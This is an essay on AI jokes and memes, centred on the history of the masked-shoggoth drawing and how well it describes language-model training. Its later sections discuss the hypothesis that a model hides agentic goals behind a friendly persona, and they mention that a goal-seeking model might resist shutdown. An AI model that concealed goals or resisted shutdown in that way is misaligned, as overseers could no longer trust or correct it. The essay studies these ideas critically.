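# How jokes and memes shape researcher and public understanding of AI risk

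## What jokes and memes are, and how folklorists study them

Jokes and memes about artificial intelligence circulate among people who build AI systems, people who study how those systems might do serious harm, critics who think that worry is misplaced, and the general public. They include captioned pictures, slogans, retold incidents, and drawings such as the masked shoggoth, which represents a chatbot as a many-eyed monster holding a smiley mask. Some contain a technical claim about how AI works, while others mainly show whose side the sender is on. Many readers probably encounter the idea of dangerous AI through jokes and memes before they encounter an argument for it, so it matters which parts of the argument the jokes and memes preserve.

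Folklorists collect and interpret what people learn from one another informally. In *What do the memes we share say about us?*, an interview from early 2021, the folklorist Lynne McNeill told Munson that folklorists were already studying jokes and urban legends on discussion boards and email lists around 1990.

### Who counts as the folk

For a long time, scholars used the word "folk" to mean villagers. According to Sims and Stephens's *Living Folklore* (second edition, 2011), many nineteenth-century collectors assumed that societies progress from a primitive stage to an educated one, and they hurried to record the customs of cultures they thought were dying. In 1965 the American folklorist Alan Dundes defined a folk more broadly, as "any group of people whatsoever who share at least one common factor" (quoted in the University of Illinois Library's *What is folklore?*). The factor can be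 an occupation, a language or a religion. Dundes added that the group must have some traditions that it calls its own, so people who share only the fact that they were born on a Tuesday would not qualify.

A profession easily meets both conditions. Its members learn official knowledge from courses and manuals, and they learn unofficial knowledge from one another, such as nicknames, cautionary tales, and a sense of what they may joke about and in front of whom. Sims and Stephens treat this informal shared knowledge as a defining feature of a folk group. Scientists have it too, and the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay studied biochemists' jokes.

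An online forum can develop a joking tradition within days, even though its members may never meet and their jokes may vanish within a week. Blank (2018) describes one case in *Folklore and the Internet*. On 31 October 2011 the sports network ESPN published an article about Tim Tebow, a struggling American football quarterback. Readers began posting jokes below it that mocked both Tebow and the network's constant coverage of him. Nearly all the jokes named some person or thing, followed by "> Tebow". At the peak, at least one new joke arrived every second. Readers voted each one up or down. Moderators deleted posts and suspended accounts, the jokers registered new accounts, and soon people were joking about the jokes. Blank spent eight days copying them down and by the fifth day had 161 pages from a single comment section. Within that week the commenters had developed a common form, a sense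 of what made a good example, and a shared opponent.

### Variants, and who tells what to whom

An item of folklore rarely has one correct version. Folklore Thursday's *Folklore as I Live and Breathe* quotes the folklorist Jan Brunvand's rule that an item keeps a fixed core while its details change from telling to telling. Each version is called a variant. A single captioned picture shows at most what one person found funny at the time, but a folklorist who collects many variants can separate the core that makes the item recognisable from the changes that show what a particular teller wanted from it.

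The origin of a joke or meme is a limited guide to its later meaning. McNeill's example is the format "how it started / how it's going", which pairs something from the past with something from the present. Its first known use showed someone's first chat with another person and the romance that followed, so a reader who knew only the origin would think the format was about courtship. In 2020 people applied it to the pandemic, because it suited a year in which little went as planned, and the digital folklore project at McNeill's university chose it as the trend of the year.

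The same joke can also serve different purposes in different settings. In *Involving the Introductory Student of Folklore in the Functional Analysis*, Burns describes a project for students at Indiana University in 1968–69. Each student collected one joke and recorded the place, the occasion, the time, who was present, their relationships to one another, and how they responded. The student then interviewed the teller for about half an hour. A joke may imply an attitude that its teller does not hold, so the student had to find out which themes the teller cared about and whether the teller also showed the attitude outside the joke. If so, telling the joke might express the attitude, and the laughter might reinforce it. Either way, the teller might simply have enjoyed the audience's attention.

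That caution also applies to AI. A researcher who posts that the world has two years left may mean it, half mean it, or want colleagues to laugh, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. Outsiders are especially likely to guess wrong. Sims and Stephens report that folklorists now ask a group's members what its lore means, after critics pointed out that observers need to know the group's language as insiders do to interpret its lore well.

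### From Dawkins's meme to Shifman's

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". He shortened a Greek word for something imitated to rhyme with "gene". His examples, as Shifman recounts in *Memes in a Digital World* (2013), ranged from melodies, catchphrases and clothing fashions to the idea of God. In Dawkins's account, memes vary, compete for people's attention, and spread or die out depending on how well they fit their surroundings.

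Memetics took shape as a research programme in the 1990s. Critics objected that nobody could agree on what counted as one meme, which made memes hard to measure, and that the comparison with genes oversimplified human behaviour. Some also thought that memetics added nothing to what anthropologists and linguists already did. The dispute that matters most for AI jokes is over how much choice people have in what they spread. On one view, memes spread like flu and people are only their hosts; the psychologist Susan Blackmore called people "meme machines". Shifman sides with the scholars who argue that people select what they copy and often change its meaning as they pass it on.

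Internet users, meanwhile, had adopted the word for something more concrete, such as a video or a captioned picture with many imitations. Shifman built on that usage, defining an internet meme as a group of items that share some characteristics and whose makers knew of the others. A picture therefore becomes a meme only when people copy it, alter it and pass the new versions on, however many people have seen the original.

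Each version has three dimensions that the next maker can keep or change. Content is the ideas and ideology it conveys. Form is what people see and hear, including the layout and the pattern of the wording. Stance is the position the sender takes towards the text, the audience and other possible speakers. It includes who may join in, whether the tone is earnest or mocking, and what the sender is trying to do by communicating.

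To see which dimensions people copy, Shifman examined 20 of the most viewed imitations of a 2007 video in which the blogger Chris Crocker tearfully begged the world to leave the singer Britney Spears alone. Nearly all kept the form, one person shouting in front of a white cloth. Only two repeated Crocker's words, and the vast majority replaced the plea with irony. The sample is small, but the pattern is lopsided enough to suggest that a format can spread widely while the opinion it started with is dropped or even reversed, so counts of views and shares are poor evidence of what people believe.

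Programmers' jokes about their AI tools show how the dimensions can be separated. Dorofeeva and Lammar (2025), in *On Jokes and Boundaries*, collected 401 memes from ProgrammerHumor.io, a site that gathers such jokes from elsewhere, and analysed 60 of them closely. In one recurring type, the AI writes a program quickly, but the programmer then loses the time saved to debugging, which means finding and fixing errors in the code. A made-up example might show a cheerful man captioned "AI writes the code: 5 minutes" above the same man in despair, captioned "I debug the code: 5 hours".

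The content is that AI writes code quickly but so badly that no time is saved. The form is two pictures, each with a short caption. The stance is that of a tired programmer complaining to others who have had the same experience. Someone selling AI tools could keep the two pictures but give the five hours to a human coder and the five minutes to the AI, which would preserve the form and reverse the content. A critic of the AI industry could repost the original as proof that companies oversell their products, which would change only the stance, from a colleague's complaint to an accusation. Dorofeeva and Lammar also found jokes that blame programmers themselves, because the AI learned its bad habits from code that people wrote.

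### Incongruity, catchphrase and legend

Most scholars of humour would explain the debugging joke by its incongruity, meaning two ways of seeing a thing that do not fit together. In this case, a tool meant to save labour creates more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* calls incongruity theory the dominant theory of humour in philosophy and psychology. It holds that people laugh when something violates their mental patterns and expectations. Some psychologists add that the pleasure lies in resolving the mismatch, or "getting" the joke. If they are right, a joke can shut people out, because someone who has never debugged anything lacks the experience to resolve this one.

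Incongruity does not always make people laugh. James Beattie, the first philosopher to analyse humour in terms of incongruity, noted in 1779 that a stronger emotion such as fear, pity or disgust can suppress amusement. In *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, Warren and McGraw (2016) complain that scholars use "incongruity" in at least four senses (surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation). They propose that humour needs a benign violation, something that seems both wrong and harmless. A polite AI chatbot with something inhuman behind it is an incongruity, and whether people laugh or shudder probably depends on how safe they feel. People can also enjoy the grotesque and the macabre without finding them funny.

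A catchphrase is a short, fixed wording that stands for a longer argument or attitude. Like a proverb, it has authority because many people have used it before, and it lets the speaker skip the reasons. Listeners who already know the reasons can fill them in, but others get only the conclusion or the mood.

Folklorists use "legend" more narrowly than everyday English, where it means a colourful exaggeration. *Legends and Tall Tales* describes a legend as a traditional story with remarkable or supernatural elements that its teller and many others regard as true. Valk (2015), in *Discursive Shifts in Legends from Demonization to Fictionalization*, finds that most definitions distinguish legends by their claim to truth. Tellers support that claim with places, times and people. Oring (1990), in *Legend Truth News*, objected that the category depends on the scholar's own disbelief, and that a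 folklorist who suspended that disbelief would have to call the story news.

The objection is a strong one for AI, because some of the strangest stories about it come from a company's own published tests. It is safer to leave falsehood out of the definition and call a legend a story that is told as true, or possibly true, and whose tellers and hearers debate whether it happened. *Fake News in the Contemporary Legend Dynamic* (2018) similarly treats telling legends as a way communities try to establish facts. McNeill's rule of thumb for distinguishing jokes from legends by their use is that people joke when they understand what is going on and hate it, and turn to legends when they hate it and don't understand it. A person can easily be in both positions about AI within the same week.

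### How companies make a chatbot, and which harms people fear

Many AI jokes assume that the audience knows how engineers make a chatbot. They start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no settled character. It may respond to a question with more questions, because some documents are lists of questions. Engineers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and engineers adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now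 add other training, such as mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. All this training leads the model to present a character to the user, called the assistant persona. Researchers disagree about how deep that character goes, and the masked shoggoth is part of that disagreement.

"AI risk" covers several kinds of severe harm. The most extreme are a loss of human control over AI systems that act against people's interests and, at worst, human extinction. People could also use AI to cause catastrophes, for example by disabling a power grid or designing a pathogen. Some writers extend the term to harms already occurring, including discriminatory decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. A joke about a robot uprising and a joke about losing a job to AI can use the same image, and people who laugh at it together may fear different things.

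### The groups

LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning where users have argued since 2009 over whether machines smarter than people would destroy humanity. Its membership overlaps with that of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of that movement ranks AI catastrophe among the most pressing problems. Staff at laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who build the systems in question, share much of the vocabulary of both groups. Critics in AI ethics concentrate on discrimination, working conditions and corporate power, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Accelerationists, who often use the label "e/acc" for effective accelerationism, want AI to advance as fast as possible and make fun of those who would slow it down.

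Programmers form a much larger group with more everyday concerns. In the jokes that Dorofeeva and Lammar studied, skilled coders rank above "vibe coders", who describe what they want in plain language and leave the code to the AI. Some of the jokes are about whether AI will replace programmers. The wider public is too varied to be one folk group, but it has its own stock of images. *Memes About AI as Sociotechnical Narratives* examined 560 memes about AI from the site Imgflip, dating from 2016 to 2025, on topics including AI takeover and AI art. Most repeated the dominant portrayals of AI, and the humour tended to obscure disagreement.

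These groups overlap, and a laboratory employee may also read LessWrong. Sims and Stephens distinguish esoteric lore, which members share among themselves about themselves, from exoteric lore, which they direct at outsiders or tell about them. A group can define itself by how it differs from others, and much of accelerationists' humor depends on other people fearing AI.

### Three questions to ask of each item

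One can ask what claim a joke or meme contains, what passing it on does among the people involved, and whether it changes what anyone believes. Each question needs its own kind of evidence. To assess the claim, one can restate the joke or drawing as a plain sentence, compare that with what researchers know about AI, and check whether other variants contain the same claim. Some jokes and memes contain hardly any claim.

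Answering the social question requires the details that Burns's students wrote down. A joke about extinction that one safety researcher tells another after work may relieve stress or confirm a friendship. If a company's chief executive tells the same joke on stage, the audience may find it candid or callous.

Belief is the hardest of the three to study. To find out whether a joke or meme changed people's beliefs, a researcher has to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, or measure the same people's opinions before and after they see it. A collection of memes is not enough evidence, and neither is a meme's popularity, because the people who share it may have already agreed with it.

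## How a drawing of a masked monster spread through AI communities

The masked shoggoth is easier to trace than most jokes because nearly all its early versions were dated posts on Twitter (now X), and several people kept copies. The drawing appeared at the end of December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within six months, a policy researcher had taught with one version, Elon Musk had posted and deleted another, and *The New York Times* had explained the drawing to the public.

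### Lovecraft's servants and Google's dreams

The American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft wrote *At the Mountains of Madness* in 1931, and the magazine *Astounding Stories* published it in 1936. In the story, explorers in Antarctica find a ruined city whose carvings record the history of its extraterrestrial builders. The builders had bred shoggoths as labourers. These were huge masses of slime that could grow eyes and limbs as a job required, and they obeyed hypnotic commands. Over millions of years, some shoggoths developed minds of their own and rebelled. Their masters put down the revolt but could no longer manage without them. When the explorers arrive, the masters are long gone, but a shoggoth still roams the ruins, imitating its masters' voices.

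People who worry about losing control of AI will see the parallel. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, adds that the shoggoths took instructions in language, although it was unclear what language meant to them. It also presents their revolt as more like a machine malfunction than a conscious uprising. These details fit chatbots surprisingly well, but the artist is not known to have mentioned them when writing about the drawing.

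People had compared AI output to shoggoths long before the drawing. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, trace the comparison to June 2015, when someone anonymously posted on Reddit a picture of what looked like several animals melted together and covered in eyes. The picture had leaked from a Google team, which described its technique publicly eight days later and released the code, called DeepDream, that July. DeepDream takes a neural network trained to recognise objects and alters a photograph to exaggerate whatever the network detects in it, so that dogs' faces appear in clouds. Reddit users named the leaked creature "puppyslug", and in one of nearly 190 comments, a user asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth.

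At that stage, people saw shoggoths in the pictures but did not compare the network that had made them to a shoggoth. Later programs such as DALL·E and Midjourney produced images from written descriptions, and users began asking them for shoggoths by name. According to Goujon and Ricci, the comparison was still based mainly on looks (eyes, tentacles, gloom) until December 2022.

### The drawing and the post it answered

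On 30 December 2022, the Twitter user @lovetheusers called GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, a mirror and wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about it, so had modified it to be understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a drawing.

The drawing shows two tentacled, many-eyed creatures in crude black lines on a white background. The left one is labeled "GPT-3" and the right one "GPT-3 + RLHF". They are otherwise mirror images, except that the right one has a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, records 621 likes after more than two months, a modest number for Twitter.

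The monster's name comes from Lovecraft, but Goujon and Ricci found that the silhouette in this first version reuses a fan wiki's picture of Gl'bgolyb, a colossal being from Andrew Hussie's webcomic *Homestuck*. Hussie's site was called MS Paint Adventures, so drawing the creatures in Microsoft Paint was a tribute as well as a quick way to make a joke.

Nishio's *Shoggoths and Masks*, a page of notes, preserves the thread in which the artist, @TetraspaceWest, answered a question about the idea. The artist said Lovecraft's beings were an existing way to signal "intelligence operating along totally different lines to humans", in contrast to the word "understandable" in the original post. The artist also denied being the first to think of it. People already imagined AI as a powerful inhuman thing that kills out of indifference, and joked that writing prompts was like chanting spells.

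Five months later the artist told *The New York Times* that the comparison didn't necessarily imply that a language model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable. O'Toole (2024) quotes the *Times* passage in *Meme in AI*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

The artist was replying to @lovetheusers, who wrote in the same thread that giving a base model a loving story and asking it to predict what came next was not manipulation, but that RLHF might be. That view expresses sympathy for the unmodified model, while the artist's remarks are closer to wariness of it. The drawing suits both attitudes because it doesn't show whether the mask protects people from the monster or wrongs the monster.

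### The variants of early 2023

On 14 January 2023 @repligate, who also writes as Janus, added a speech bubble in which the creature on the right says that it simply behaves as its creators programmed it to. Goujon and Ricci read this as accusing OpenAI, whose decisions led to the faults that people were blaming on ChatGPT. It seems at least as likely to be a parody of the disclaimers that ChatGPT recited when users asked about its nature.

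Janus had proposed in *Simulators*, an essay published on LessWrong in September 2022, that a base model is best understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, none of which is the model itself. On 26 January the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summarised the essay for a much larger readership. He named two sections of his post after the maskless and the masked shoggoth, as Lambert notes in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a set of slides for a course on how engineers turn base models into assistants. The artist responded with a coloured version, in which the right-hand creature had a greenish body and a bright yellow mask, and said it had been fun to watch the meme evolve in real time. That same day @AlvaroDeMenard posted a version that replaced the shoggoth with Leviathan, a giant whose body is made up of the king's subjects, from the title page of Thomas Hobbes's book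 about the state.

The largest change came on 5 February, when @anthrupad posted a far more elaborate drawing that showed one creature instead of two. A pinkish human face protrudes from a mass of eyes and mouths, and a feeler extends from the face's mouth and curls around a small yellow smiley. Labels with arrows match each part to a stage of training. The monstrous body represents unsupervised learning, the text prediction that produces a base model. The human face represents supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley represents RLHF, with the note "cherry on top".

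That note refers to another picture that AI researchers pass around. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, compared machine learning to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, the icing was supervised learning and the cherry was reinforcement learning. LeCun meant that a machine can learn far more from unlabelled data than from occasional rewards. @anthrupad borrowed the cherry and combined this claim about how much each stage contributes with a claim about what lies underneath the mask.

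Someone who had never heard of RLHF could learn little from the December drawing. The labelled version, which Lambert calls the most-shared rendition, at least gives the names and order of the training stages. It also makes the friendly part look tiny, suggesting that the later stages change very little, which may not be true even if the labels are in the right order.

By contrast, the version Musk posted on 22 February was one of those that explained the least. It showed a greenish creature, made with Midjourney, partly covered by a chatbot's stock sentence about being trained to give helpful, informative and objective responses. The polite sentence serves as the mask, and the image has no training stages or before-and-after comparison. Know Your Meme counted 72,000 likes before Musk deleted it, the most of any version and more than a hundred times as many as the original had received.

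In early March Helen Toner used @anthrupad's drawing for a thread explaining how companies train language models. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board. The thread went through the three stages, then explained the cake reference, and received nearly 700,000 views. Four days later Know Your Meme had a page about the meme. In May the engineer Chip Huyen included the drawing in a widely read guide to RLHF.

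Meanwhile, other users applied the image to subjects with little connection to AI training. "Shoggoth GF" diagrams labelled the monster as a girlfriend who is sweet on the outside and increasingly alien within. Goujon and Ricci object that these reduce women to AI systems with a manipulative nature behind an attentive mask. They also found people who identified with the monster when sharing the picture, comparing RLHF to the masks that social life seems to demand of neurodivergent or very shy people. On 7 March, the accelerationist Beff Jezos turned the joke on the people who had made it popular, asking whether the real shoggoth was "the doomers we made along the way".

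### How Goujon and Ricci studied it

Goujon and Ricci searched X for posts that contained "shoggoth", or the misspelling "shogoth", together with a term such as "AI", "RLHF" or "learning". They collected 2,520 posts and kept 1,271 after cleaning the data. These dated from February 2014 to January 2024 and included 630 images. They mapped the images by visual similarity and distinguished 16 groups. Four groups correspond to successive versions of the meme. Others include early computer-made pictures in which people had spotted shoggoths, @anthrupad's work, combinations with other memes, soft toys and figurines, and press pictures. Goujon and Ricci also read forum threads, blogs, academic preprints and newspaper articles to understand what people were doing with the images.

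Posts were rare until February 2023, when their number rose steeply. About five months of rapid variation followed, then a gradual decline that the *New York Times* article briefly interrupted.

Goujon and Ricci distinguish two uses of the analogy. In the first, "letting-know", a person posts a shoggoth, or puts one on a mug, to show that they belong to the group that follows AI alignment and understands the reference. The early drawings suited this use because two scribbled monsters under two technical labels meant nothing to most people. Goujon and Ricci describe them as a shibboleth, a sign that insiders use to recognise one another. In the second use, "knowing-how", people use the analogy to explain how language models work. Toner's thread is the clearest example.

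Using the picture to signal membership and using it to explain AI reinforced each other. When insiders shared it to show they belonged, more people saw it, and puzzled outsiders asked what it meant. Their questions prompted people to write explanations, for which @anthrupad's version was already well suited. The explanations then introduced the picture to a larger audience. Explaining it well also became a way to show membership, because it demonstrated an understanding of both the technology and the joke.

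The order of events fits this account. The cryptic drawing came before the labelled one, and the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper articles came after Toner's thread. But we can't tell from the dates why people shared the picture. A person who reposted Toner's picture could have wanted to teach, to belong, or both. Microsoft also released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the chatbot's strange conversations became a national story in the United States. Interest in any striking picture of a chatbot would probably have risen that month, even without a feedback loop between insiders and outsiders.

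The corpus also has gaps because it relies on a word search of a single platform. The search misses posts that show the picture without naming the monster, and the original reply has no caption in Know Your Meme's reproduction. It also misses posts in other scripts. Nishio's notes, for example, are translated from Japanese, where "shoggoth" is written ショゴス. Deleted posts are another problem, and Goujon and Ricci had to cite Musk's from an archive.

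They read LessWrong and Reddit, but their timeline counts only posts on X, and a count from either forum might have peaked at a different time. Nobody outside the labs can count how often staff sent each other the drawing in private chats or joked about it over lunch. Those exchanges may matter most for a picture that signals membership. The corpus also includes only people who posted, and most people who saw the drawing presumably scrolled past it and left no record of what they thought.

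### What changed when outsiders took it up

*The New York Times* published Kevin Roose's article about the meme on 30 May 2023, under a headline calling the shoggoth "an Octopus-like Creature". Two weeks later, CNBC asked a leading Lovecraft scholar for an opinion. The coverage explained the picture to readers who had never visited LessWrong, although the explanations in circulation differed.

According to Know Your Meme, the mask hides AI's "true powers" so that companies can sell it to the public. Its guide for newcomers, *What Is The 'Waluigi Effect,' 'Roko's Basilisk,' 'Paperclip Maximizer' And 'Shoggoth'?* (2023), similarly said that some people think developers are stifling AI's vast potential. This reading makes the drawing a complaint about restrictions. O'Toole took it to mean that AI systems are indifferent to human needs and that the mask lets them pretend to care. O'Toole's interpretation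 goes well beyond the artist's comments to the *Times*, which O'Toole quotes in the same message.

Two commenters on the Know Your Meme entry interpreted the meme very differently. One, whose comment was rated higher, complained that popular chatbots were too restricted to be enjoyable, and apparently wanted the mask removed. The other, jimrandomh, warned that laypeople would think the meme was a joke, and insisted that it was an "entirely unironic" attempt to communicate what these systems are and that humanity was not on track to survive.

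Professional writers tended to keep the monster and change what it stood for. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) argued that language models resemble much older systems, namely markets and bureaucracies. They attributed the meme's success to an influential community of Silicon Valley rationalists who fear that AI will displace or destroy humanity. That explains why some early sharers cared so much, but it doesn't account for the girlfriend diagrams or the engineers who wanted an illustration of RLHF. In a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) described the picture's meaning to insiders more sympathetically, as an attempt to capture the underlying weirdness of programs that people keep mistaking for human personalities.

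In *The Octopus Is Back*, the historian Antoinette Burton (2024) saw the creature, which she called "Shoggy", as an octopus. She connected it to Victorian cartoons in which an octopus with the head of John Bull, the personification of England, gripped a colony with each tentacle. The drawing resembles those cartoons but doesn't derive from them, since Lovecraft's shoggoth has no fixed shape and the drawing's silhouette came from a webcomic. An image can still acquire meaning from what its viewers already know. Burton wanted her comparison to make readers think less about the mystery of AI and more about racial bias in healthcare and criminal justice, harms that did not come up in the original exchange.

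Others objected to having a monster at all. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the comparison demeans the characters that models produce instead of clarifying what they are. By contrast, *Shoggoths with Smiley Faces* (2025), a post on the horror fiction blog Tellers of Weird Tales, reserves the word "monsters" for people eager to merge with machines or be replaced by them.

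Insiders also broadened the image to cover differences between how an institution presents itself and how it works. In November 2023, *Reckoning with the Shoggoth of AI*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, applied it to OpenAI, with ChatGPT as the company's smiling public face and secretive research underneath. The article also applied it to the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

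### Stickers, soft toys and a new word

The shoggoth had also become merchandise. Goujon and Ricci found it on stickers, clothing, mugs and badges, and Burton noted that it was for sale on the online marketplace Etsy. A soft toy considerably changes the image's effect, since its owner can hug a creature that was supposed to be beyond human understanding. Even without a caption, a sticker on a laptop at a conference can start a conversation with someone who recognises the shoggoth or prompt others to ask about it.

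Lambert's slides include a photograph of shoggoth stickers from a party that the newsletter held in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Lambert also writes in the slides that the meme is "stronger than ever" in many ways. This is the impression of a host who was giving away stickers, and no count supports it. But it may be consistent with the decline that Goujon and Ricci measured, because once everyone in a field knows a picture, fewer people have a reason to post it with an explanation.

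Lambert now thinks the meme is less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models, especially as companies expand other kinds of reinforcement learning. Yet his course presents the shoggoth as "necessary lore." His students learn the joke along with RLHF itself, which newcomers in 2022 had to know about before they could get the joke.

Some insiders now use the word without the picture. In a comment on the 2026 LessWrong essay, a member of Lightcone, the team that runs the site, reported that colleagues say "shoggoth" instead of naming a particular model, as in "I asked shoggoth". The commenter explained that saying "I asked Claude" encourages people to think of the model as human, while saying "shoggoth" reminds them that they are working with something alien that they don't fundamentally understand or trust. Another commenter corrected the essay's account of the original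 drawing, which was by then more than three years old. The essay's author knew Lovecraft's letters well enough to cite them by page, but had described the drawing as satirising the idea that RLHF merely masks an alien nature. The artist had in fact agreed with that idea, and the essay's author changed the wording.

A recent variant, Accidental Intelligence's *Apocalypse Mascots*, by Joseph Bianchi, is a joke add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It puts a creature called Yoggy above the line where the user types. Yoggy grows eyes when the agent reads the user's files and hands when it edits them. While it works, it holds up the smiley that, in Bianchi's words, "the doomers drew on it in 2022". Users can hide the monster, but the smiley stays on the screen. Bianchi mocks people who put a plush face on software that reads their email, as well as people who advertise their p(doom),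 the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, with the same software open in another tab.

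## What the masked monster gets right and wrong about language models

Engineers use the masked shoggoth as a diagram as well as a joke, so its accuracy matters. Someone who takes the drawing literally will probably believe three things: that a base model is unlike a person, that the assistant's friendly manner is a thin layer on top, and that something with aims of its own lies beneath. None of these beliefs implies the others. A very strange machine might have no aims, and a thin layer of manners might cover a thoroughly human-like character. The drawing is frightening because of the third belief, which has the weakest evidence.

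@anthrupad's version of February 2023 is the easiest to check, because its labels tie parts of the creature to stages of training.

### The body and the face

The many-eyed body stands for the base model and suggests to viewers that the model is alien. In some ways it is, since it learns language by predicting text from the internet, which is not how children learn to speak. In Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, Scott Alexander recounts telling an early GPT model to write a poem about trees. It bungled the request because it was continuing a text rather than following an instruction. Finished assistants can be odd too. Some that could do advanced mathematics have given 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

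Language models can evidently sound human without making human-like choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose differently from people when they could pick their own goals in a learning task. Telling the models to behave like human participants barely reduced the difference, and it remained when the researchers replaced the names of goals and actions with nonsense words.

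The meme is less accurate about what the monster's body contains, since nearly all the text a model learns from came from people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that one of Anthropic's base models completed. Linda wants a job reference from David, an ex-colleague who secretly wants the same job, and David gives her a lukewarm one. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of what both characters want and what Linda doesn't know. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for information about emotion inside models. The probes worked as well on base models as on the assistants made from them. Later training rearranged this information but didn't create it.

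The human face stands for supervised fine-tuning, but in 2021 Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model just by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. A viewer of the meme could easily miss this and infer that engineers attached the face to something with nothing human about it. Assistants also have human habits that nobody seems to have taught them. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Engineers probably didn't reward that answer, and the model was more likely drawing on the many people in its training text who own blazers.

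@anthrupad's drawing fits this evidence better than @TetraspaceWest's original because its human face grows out of the body. In the original, the only friendly thing is an object on the end of a tentacle.

### The smiley

The smiley stands for RLHF, and because it is tiny, viewers infer that this training changes little and could easily be undone. This inference conflates how much the training changes inside the model with how much it changes the model's behavior.

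Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, does seem to change a model's internals only modestly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding a trait's vector to that activity makes the model show more of the trait. The researchers extracted vectors from unfinished base models, some from early in pretraining, and found that they could still steer the finished assistant. Pretraining had already established each trait, and post-training "only tunes its volume". Marks and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared the features (recurring patterns of activity) of a base model and its post-trained version and found that fewer than 1% were new.

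Post-training still matters a great deal to how a model behaves. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to give models a desirable AI character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the specially trained model scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training, which the researchers concluded was necessary to turn the values into behaviour.

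Post-training also seems to give a model something like a recognisable self. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some post-trained models can pick out their own writing from a sentence or two, while earlier work found that base models can't. The paper argues that these models are recognising the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes. That character is also hard to remove. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that features associated with the Assistant stayed active to varying degrees when models played other roles.

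The smiley's small size roughly matches how little new machinery post-training builds, but it greatly understates how much post-training changes behaviour. The picture also leaves out the other reinforcement learning that companies have since added.

### The limb that holds the mask

The limb holding up the mask does not correspond to any stage of training. Fine-tuning and RLHF adjust the same network that learned to predict text, and neither creates a separate mask or a hand to hold it. But the limb is the source of the drawing's most alarming idea, which is that the creature can put the mask down.

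Marks and colleagues turn that idea into a hypothesis, the masked-shoggoth view, in which the language model has agency of its own and plays the Assistant only to pursue inscrutable goals. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, preferring some futures to others, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred futures. Their hypothesis goes further than what the artist told the *Times*.

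Lambert describes a branch of shoggoth lore about moments when the mask slips, which fans treat as glimpses of the creature underneath. One example is the "glitch tokens" that Rumbelow and Watkins reported in February 2023, odd strings of text that made models behave bizarrely.

Most of the slips that Marks and colleagues report are duller. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model continued it as part of a data file from a programmer's notebook. When a user's entire message to Claude Opus 4.5 was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the model replied with a long stretch of computer code. Both look like guesses about what kind of document the text came from. Marks and colleagues count such behaviour against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because post-trained models typically show no more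 sign of coherent goals outside conversations than base models do. I find this argument incomplete, because a shoggoth that was patient enough to hide its goals could produce the same output.

### Simulators and their characters

Janus's "Simulators" suggests how a model could produce the Assistant's words without an agent behind the mask, by comparing a base model to a law of physics. The laws of physics govern both a falling rock and a scheming politician, and have no goals for either. Similarly, a base model applies the same learned rule whether it is continuing a love letter or a threat from Darth Vader. Janus called the rule the simulator and the characters simulacra. Earlier writers on AI safety had imagined an agent pursuing a built-in goal, a genie following orders or an oracle answering questions, and Janus argued that GPT was none of these.

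Janus also argued against the weaker idea that a base model at least wants to predict text well. An agent with that desire should steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself and resist shutdown. Pretraining doesn't encourage any of this. The model predicts text that already exists, and its output never affects what it sees next, so training can't reward it for the consequences of its words. Alexander gives the example of a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript and might phone a librarian at Oxford to ask what it says. Given the same task, GPT would just predict the text, even though it could perhaps explain how to make the call.

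This argument covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own output, and engineers reward it according to the results. A 2022 argument that GPT-3 had no goals therefore can't settle whether a model trained for months on long tasks has any.

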